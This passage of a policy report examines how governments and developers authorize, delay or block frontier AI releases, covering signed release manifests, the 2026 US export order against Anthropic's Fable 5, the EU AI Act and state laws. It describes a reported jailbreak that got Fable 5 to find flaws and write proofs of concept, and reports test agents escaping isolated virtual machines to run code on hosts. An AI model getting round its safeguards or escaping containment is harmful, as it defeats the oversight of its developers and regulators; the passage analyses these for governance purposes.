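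Reporting after approval is more feasible. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor it and switch it off within hours, while a drug company cannot retrieve pills people have already taken. But it is difficult to decide what to report. Khan recounts that the US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see most incidents.

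Speed is also a problem. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs in roughly ten months, and by then an AI company may have replaced its model more than once. Still, two features of the drug system are worth copying. Applicants pay fees that fund much of the reviewing, and a drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses its target date.

The power to refuse authorization is of little use without the evidence to decide when to refuse. The FAA left much of the certification work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and investigators later found that the company had not fully explained a change to the flight-control software. Regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019 after two crashes that killed 346 people. The case suggests that company control of certification work is risky, although Saparning describes Boeing's control as a competitive advantage that an AI certification system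 could reproduce.

### SAGE and the signed release manifest

An approval that describes the exact system and lapses when the system changes would solve part of the stability problem. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes such an approval in the form of a release manifest, a signed file that software checks before it lets a model run. The file identifies the model, its instructions, its tools and the way the service directs requests. It also lists risk limits, test results, open findings, the approvers' roles and an expiry date. The release rule is

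Rel = 1 if Verify(σ) ∧ *t* < *t*_exp ∧ *O* = ∅ ∧ *A* ∧ *M* ∧ *R* ∧ *S* ∧ *X* ∧ (*q̄*_d ≤ *β*_d for every *d*), and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∧ means "and", so every condition must hold. The signature σ must be valid, the current time *t* must be earlier than the expiry time, and the list *O* of findings that block release must be empty. Access controls (*A*), monitoring (*M*), rollback to an earlier approved version (*R*), security (*S*) and approval (*X*) must all be ready. In every risk domain *d*, such as cyber or fraud, the measured risk *q̄* must not exceed the limit *β*.

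The table applies the rule to two invented requests concerning the same model.

| Condition | Release to vetted defenders | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Yes | Yes |
| Not expired | Checked 1 February, expires 1 March | Checked 1 February, expires 1 March |
| No blocking findings | None open | One open: a jailbreak that nobody has fixed |
| Access, monitoring, rollback, security, approval | All ready | All ready |
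| Cyber risk within its limit | 0.02 against a limit of 0.03 | 0.02 against a limit of 0.01 |
| Other risks within their limits | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Rel = 1, so the release may go ahead | Rel = 0, so the model stays offline |

Fixing the jailbreak would not be enough to permit the wide release, because the cyber risk would still exceed its limit and a good score elsewhere cannot compensate. The permission for defenders lapses on 1 March. If the developer gives the model a new tool before then, the manifest will no longer match the system, and the developer will need new evaluations and signatures.

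Eslamimehr proves that making any condition worse cannot turn a refusal into a pass. This follows directly from requiring every condition to be met, but someone can still loosen a limit. If someone raises the cyber limit for the wide release to 0.02, the jailbreak is the only remaining reason to refuse it. In Eslamimehr's comparison of eight models on a score for harmful answers, a ceiling of 0.034 admits all eight and a ceiling of zero admits four. Whoever sets the limits and signs the file therefore holds the power. Eslamimehr calls for independent security and safety approvers, but the rule would work the same way if both worked for the developer. For SAGE to provide independent authorization, an outside body would have to hold one of the signing keys and control the limits.

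Nobody has yet shown that the gate works in a company. Eslamimehr states that the release checks, key custody and rollback are specifications. A verification program confirmed that a simplified eight-state model of the lifecycle never goes live without meeting its conditions. This is a useful check on the logic, but it can't show whether staff would record a blocking finding the night before a launch. The paper's experiment sent 84 prompts to each of ten AI models and scored some of the answers, so it provides little evidence about the release gate.

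### Certificates that an authority can revoke

Saparning would authorize each deployment separately. A deployment here includes the model, its data, the actions available to it, human oversight, the means of shutting it down and its intended use. The same model could therefore be authorized to scan a hospital's software for flaws but not to attack the hospital's network in a security exercise.

The system would give each deployment scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and would approve it only if every score reached a threshold set for that country and field. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 70, a control score of 74 with an interval from 68 to 80 would pass the ordinary rule but fail the stricter one. However, Saparning defines the risk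 score as the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. The rule makes sense only if high scores mean low risk.

An approved deployment gets a digitally signed certificate that states its scope, conditions and expiry date and contains a fingerprint of the evidence. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, or if evidence turns out to be false, the system changes beyond its approved scope, or regulators tighten the thresholds. Anyone relying on the certificate could check its status in a public log. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

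The signatures would show that nobody had altered the evidence since the authority received it, but a signed test report could still be false. Saparning reports no trial with a regulator, an insurer or a developer, so it is unknown whether different assessors would give the same system similar scores. Insurance also does little to restrain the most dangerous users of a security capability, because a criminal with stolen weights does not need cover to operate, as a hospital might.

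### What OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published in early June 2026, proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the agency has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal therefore fails the third condition for independent authorization.

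OpenAI argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise and no single gatekeeper. Khan grants that keeping a government censor out of the decision has legitimate value, but objects that the duty would constrain developers least when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline, which would keep pressure on the agency to finish without rewarding a developer for the agency's delay. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It also called for shared safety thresholds for slowing or stopping development. OpenAI still offered the June blueprint as the route to federal rules, so it had not clearly accepted that an agency could refuse a release.

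Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published about a week after OpenAI's blueprint, asks for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a separate framework, which would require developers to hire independent evaluators and give them access to unredacted reports and the most capable models. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. One option would let the agency seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

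This is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. In the option that Anthropic describes most fully, the agency responds to missing reports, poor evaluations or a finding that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk. Developers would not need its approval before each release. One of the suggested safeguards would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so the developer or an evaluator would have to report the danger first. That protects companies from an arbitrary official, but if an evaluator missed a dangerous capability, the agency would have no grounds to act.

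In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given "employee-like access" to the testing nonprofit METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators with such access can learn things that they couldn't learn by testing the finished model. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Embedded evaluators can see much more evidence than most outside testers, but they cannot refuse authorization, and under a voluntary arrangement they depend on the company for access.

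On 30 November Amodei went further, calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and for blocking the training or deployment of models whose capabilities outrun their safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use. This would bring outside control to the stages at which some of the summer's incidents happened. A check before public release would come too late for them. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

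Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors. Anthropic currently waits 14 days and exempts safety work. A fixed wait gives people time to study a model but doesn't require anyone to approve it. Amodei's plan would come closer to independent authorization because a qualified agency could extend the wait.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. An analysis from Fudan University does describe the proposals partly as a way to build credibility and strengthen the company's market position. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports and has evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost some rivals. But the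 same law would let an agency act against Anthropic's models, and a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

The companies also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants a federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that Congress could do this quickly, while CAISI's methods and a supply of qualified assessors would take years to develop, so the state rules would end before the federal ones worked. Anthropic would accept federal pre-emption only if the new law were at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only for the specific functions that the law covers. That condition would prevent the worst version of the gap if Congress judged the federal system by what it could already do when the state laws lapsed.

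## What governments can require, delay or block

None of these proposals is law in the United States, and no federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. But a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide for more than two weeks in June 2026. The department relied on export rules that it had mostly applied to goods and technical knowledge. The European Union has AI-specific powers, including the power to recall models, but does not approve models before release. California and New York mostly require companies to disclose information.

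### Voluntary access, then an order

Until June 2026, federal testing depended on agreements with the companies. In May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none. But the centre lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so it needed the companies' consent to test their models.

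President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

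The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose which partners get it early. A company that planned to give banks and hospitals early access would therefore give the government access first. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release. The order contains no procedure for what happens if officials find something alarming.

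Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. However, a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including any power to stop a release. Ten days later, Commerce used one of its existing powers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, adds that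 Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June letting Anthropic provide it without a licence to listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Capacity reports that about 100 agencies and companies were approved. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses a model, because Commerce knew who the partners were but could not know which members of the public would use Fable 5.

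Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that, on the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, then limited the launch at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described this as a short-term step and that Sam Altman said the process was not "quite" what the company considered optimal. There is no public sign of a legal order to OpenAI. But the request came while its main competitor's best public model was offline, so OpenAI could hardly assume that refusing was safe.

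On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan reports that in exchange Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced more pre-release testing with the government and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

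As reported, none of these commitments required Anthropic to show that the jailbreak no longer worked. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Without seeing the evaluation, other developers cannot tell which change persuaded him.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says companies can decline the tests of their models' offensive abilities. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed the framework was finished gave no details of its contents. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions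 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner says it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, announced in December, suggest that it does not stop all such sharing.

The reasons for keeping cyber test tasks secret don't apply to the rules on which models the framework covers, what a company must hand over or how it can challenge a finding.

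How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a company that stays out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House hearing in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). A company can still decline the tests, but it knows that Commerce might respond with another letter.

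### Is a prompt an export?

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a federal rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China, usually for dealings with specific customers. But Just Security considers the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

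Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick claimed. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

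The second ground fits the order poorly because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national, including the Canadian employees of an American customer. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer might use a Canadian's account, but an export rule that applies only to foreigners would not stop the officer from using an American's.

A larger difficulty is that Anthropic was not sending its model anywhere. Users typed questions, and the weights stayed on the company's servers. Commerce could try to identify the export in three ways:

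- **The weights.** These are the technology itself, and giving a foreign employee access to them on American soil probably counts as a "deemed export", which the law treats like a shipment to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this the cleanest fit. It would not reach ordinary customers, however, and it could keep some of Anthropic's own researchers from repairing the flaw that worried the government.
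- **The answers.** Export rules define technology to include certain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's order covered the models and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to build.
- **Access to the running model.** The order took this approach. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a customer who sends a prompt sees neither the weights nor the code.

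Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that access is a release. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that under three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that BIS still has the opinions on its website.

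Commerce's best reply is that access can transfer much of a model's capability without its weights through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The argument is serious, but it applies mainly to people who send huge numbers of prompts, and the order covered every foreign user from the first prompt. The object-code exception also suggests that access does not count as a release just because extraction is possible with enough work.

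In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that Commerce did not already have this power. That evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency claims, but together with the advisory opinions it makes Commerce's position look weak. Commerce had a plausible case for controlling the weights but a much weaker one for controlling ordinary use.

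Export law also has a gap for open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that these models have so far avoided export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain a file after publication. The government used export law to stop a hosted model that its developer could monitor and switch off, but has so far not used it to stop open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

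### What the government showed, and who could object

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made most of the government's public case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks claimed the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable.

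Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and the letter contained no specifics. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. By its account, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

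People familiar with Amazon's concerns described them slightly differently to Axios, saying the jailbreak let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, which are small programs that demonstrate a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation.

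These accounts can all be largely true, because defenders and attackers can both use such a program, as they can the FreeBSD exploit. To judge whether the order was justified, an outsider would need to know which flaws Fable 5 had exploited, whether people still ran the vulnerable software, and whether GPT-5.5 could do the same work. An independent laboratory could have checked the claim about GPT-5.5 within days.

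Kessler later denied that the order was a reaction to a call from Amazon's chief executive and told Congress that it followed the government's own evaluation of the risk. The government has not published that evaluation. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Amazon's involvement also counts somewhat in the government's favour, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little financial reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product.

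Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order quickly. It could apply for licences customer by customer, but that was unworkable for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Under the export regulations, a person directly harmed by a BIS decision can generally appeal to the Under Secretary, who was Kessler himself. Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts normally review federal agencies. In a lawsuit, Anthropic would probably have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

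One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the legal protection for informational materials covered Fable 5's output. Legion dropped the case after Fable 5 returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore did not settle whether a prompt is an export.

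An "is informed" letter also requires less review than an export licence application. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler testified that such a letter doesn't need their formal approval, and that this one did not go through an interagency review. More officials would therefore have considered a request to let one foreign customer use Fable 5 than considered the order that barred all foreign customers from using it.

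### Was it worth acting so fast?

A government that waits for proof may act too late. If a model has hundreds of millions of users, any of them could use a jailbreak, and a stolen exploit keeps working after the developer repairs the model's safeguards. Suspending a hosted model, by contrast, is easy to reverse. The law firm Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

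Suppose, with invented figures, that each day offline costs customers and defenders $50 million, and that a serious jailbreak would add $1 billion of damage for each day it remained usable. A shutdown is then worthwhile if officials put the chance that the jailbreak is serious above 5%. An alarming call from a credible partner might well be enough to raise their estimate above this low threshold.

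But if other public models offer nearly the same help, as Anthropic claimed, and the jailbreak therefore adds only $20 million of damage a day, the shutdown costs more than the damage it prevents, even if the jailbreak is certainly real. Whether GPT-5.5 offered similar help thus mattered more than whether a jailbreak existed, since Anthropic had conceded when it released Fable 5 that some jailbreaks would exist. Officials could not be expected to settle this in an afternoon, but the case for acting on a suspicion weakens each day that nobody checks it. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", but an order that expired after a few days unless officials justified it in writing would have let them act just as quickly.

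Security experts argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter that had more than 80 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the letter's claim that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Stamos said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. If so, the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still use other models.

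Moussouris argued that no fix for this jailbreak would leave the model just as useful for defence, because defenders want it to find and demonstrate flaws. Her point applies to safeguards generally. Axios reports a related fear that companies will strip out defensive features to avoid the same treatment, while Chinese developers and state hackers keep theirs. Some signatories work for firms that use such tools, so they had an interest in getting the models back, but that doesn't weaken the argument. The critics' claim that there was no real risk is less well supported, because they had not seen the government's evaluation either.

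The order's wording also did not match its aim. If Fable 5 really was a usable cyber weapon, American criminals were a danger as well as foreign ones, but the order restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic shut the model down for Americans too, but only because it could not sort its users by nationality. If it could have verified nationality immediately, it could have complied with the order while leaving the jailbreak available to Americans.

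At the July hearing, Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether more enforcement funding was the right answer. Kessler replied that more regulation does not equal more national security. But an unpublished rule still binds the company that receives it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control based on technical criteria, so that every developer would know what triggers it. This would address the complaint about singling out one company, but it would still be unclear whether remote access is an export.

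### The European Union's powers after release

Some European lawmakers responded to the shutdown by calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and demanding that Europe have its own AI. The EU has legal powers over American models, but only within its own market. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. The test does not depend on hacking ability, so a capable model can qualify even if it is poor at security work.

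The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also keep the model and its infrastructure secure and report serious incidents. These duties apply to every provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

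The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how providers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show compliance, while other providers must do so in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

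A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the signatory has searched early and publicly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter for cyber tests, since few outside groups can run anything like AISI's cyber ranges.

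The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch. A provider can submit a poor report and release the model the same day, leaving the Commission to act afterwards. Under independent authorization, the provider would have to wait for the regulator's approval. Not requiring approval also spares the AI Office from having to judge every launch on the developer's schedule.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through the provider's online service or to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by warning of a concrete risk. When an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern,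 the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first try to agree on commitments with the provider and make them binding.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it. If the Fable 5 dispute had happened under these rules, the Commission would have needed an evaluation and reasons before demanding a recall, and Anthropic would have had a clearer way to challenge the decision. The model would probably have stayed online longer in the meantime, which would have been harmful if Sacks was right about the jailbreak.

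EU law only partly covers internal deployment. A model that a company uses only internally, without serving others or affecting people's rights, is generally not on the market, so its provider does not have to file a report on it. The code calls for signatories to manage risks throughout the model's life and to describe in the Model Report how they use the model to develop other models. The AI Office may therefore not learn about risky internal use until the company is ready to sell the model, which would have been too late for the incidents of summer 2026. A recall order for an open-weight model could only stop the provider from distributing more copies in Europe.

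### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest American equivalent to the disclosure part of the EU system. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and whether it uses outside evaluators. It must follow this framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

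SB 53 is more useful than the EU rules in one respect, because it covers what happens inside the company. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. The law protects staff who report serious dangers. But the developer writes the summary itself, and the office cannot test a model or delay its release.

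Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with the supply of outside assessors. SB 813 originally proposed that the state designate private organizations to certify AI systems, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would have been optional, so a private organization could have denied a developer that protection but could not have blocked a release. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules on conflicts of interest and a way for people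 to report an auditor's misconduct. It would have made audits more trustworthy, but it would not have required frontier developers to have one.

New York came closer to blocking releases. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, but the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final law largely follows California's in relying on published frameworks and reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

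### Pledges, consent and unfinished federal law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal penalty for breaking it. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the company, but the company would still decide whether to stop a release.

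The UK's AISI also relies on companies' consent. It has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a launch or fine anyone. If its testers had found on Zero Energy that GPT-6.2 Astra was too dangerous to release, they could have warned OpenAI, ministers and the public, but they could not have delayed the launch. Companies might share less with a regulator that has legal powers, though the EU may have a way around that because it can fine a provider that refuses access.

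The Remote Access Security Act, now in Congress, would settle whether Commerce can control foreign use of a hosted model, but it would not supply a test for which models deserve such control. Legislators have also drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would create a statutory AI security review agency and replace emergency export controls and private pressure with a standard evaluation and proportionate remedies. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. Such a statute could fix the main faults of the June order by covering users of every nationality, giving officials a deadline to produce evidence, and allowing appeals to someone outside the deciding agency.

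The table compares the regimes in force or agreed by December 2026, together with New York's law. "Recall" means making a developer withdraw a model it has already released.

| Regime | See | Test | Delay | Block | Recall | Fine | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary testing (CAISI agreements, June order, August framework) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Only with the developer's consent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Only with the developer's consent |
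| US export-control letter | Commerce, through licence applications | Nobody | Commerce, until it grants a licence | Commerce, for foreign nationals; authority over hosted models disputed | Commerce, in effect, for hosted models | Commerce; courts for criminal penalties | Yes, for foreign staff |
| EU AI Act | Commission | Commission, or experts it appoints | Commission, only by restricting a model | Commission, after an evaluation; no routine approval | Commission | Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly, mostly once the model is on the market |
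| California SB 53 | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Courts, at the attorney general's request, up to $1 million per violation | Yes, through the framework and regular summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public; state oversight office | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Largely as in California |
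| White House Accord | External auditor | No government power | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Promised internal controls, with no legal force |
| UK AI Security Institute | AISI, if the developer agrees | AISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Only with the developer's consent |

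## Staged release and vetted access

Unless a government intervenes, the developer decides who gets a model first and when others follow. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and sets conditions in advance for expanding access and for reducing it again. For example, a developer might start with 50 organizations and admit 150 more once maintainers have repaired 80% of the severe flaws that the first group reported. It might return to the original 50 if the number of unrepaired reports exceeds a set limit, or if somebody misuses an account.

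Like a staged release, a slow launch reaches people in batches, but only time or server capacity separates the batches. International Business Times reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend it to all approved customers in the same tier over the following weeks. OpenAI may have internal conditions for that expansion, but the timetable doesn't show what would halt it.

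On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it could not offer the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview to everyone until it had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough, and that to its knowledge no developer had them yet. A week later it released Fable 5, which Quartz (2026) describes as its first general release of a model in the Mythos class. Fable 5's classifiers diverted cybersecurity requests. This avoided the hard part of Anthropic's condition, precision, because classifiers that block nearly everything don't need to tell defenders from attackers.

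### Staff come first

A model's first users are usually the developer's own employees, often with access to the company's most sensitive systems. This internal deployment is the first stage of a release and can make the later stages safer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to test its own systems, including those it uses to train models. In controlled tests, agents combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions. Developers rely on similar isolation to contain models during testing, so it makes sense to attack that isolation before giving outsiders access.

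Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced on 30 November, applies to this stage and is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

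Two weeks is a short time to learn how a capable model behaves. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours, so only seven such runs would fit back to back in 14 days. If a model stayed within its authorized scope in all seven, its true violation rate could still be as high as 35%. A 90-day wait, the longest in Amodei's proposal for a law, would fit 50 runs and lower that limit to about 6% if the model stayed within scope in all of them. Running copies in parallel helps a lot, but someone still has to read the results.

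The wait would be a stage in the stricter sense if a named person had to review the tests on day 14 and could refuse to go on. Other recent decisions at Anthropic come closer. According to The Straits Times, the company has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It will also extend the delay to its next training run if it hasn't made satisfactory progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic says the delay has helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

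### Choosing who goes next

Differential access means giving defenders better or earlier access to a capability than other people get. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for AI developers, sets out three approaches for increasingly risky cyber abilities:

- **Promote access.** The developer spreads a low-risk ability widely and encourages defenders to adopt it.
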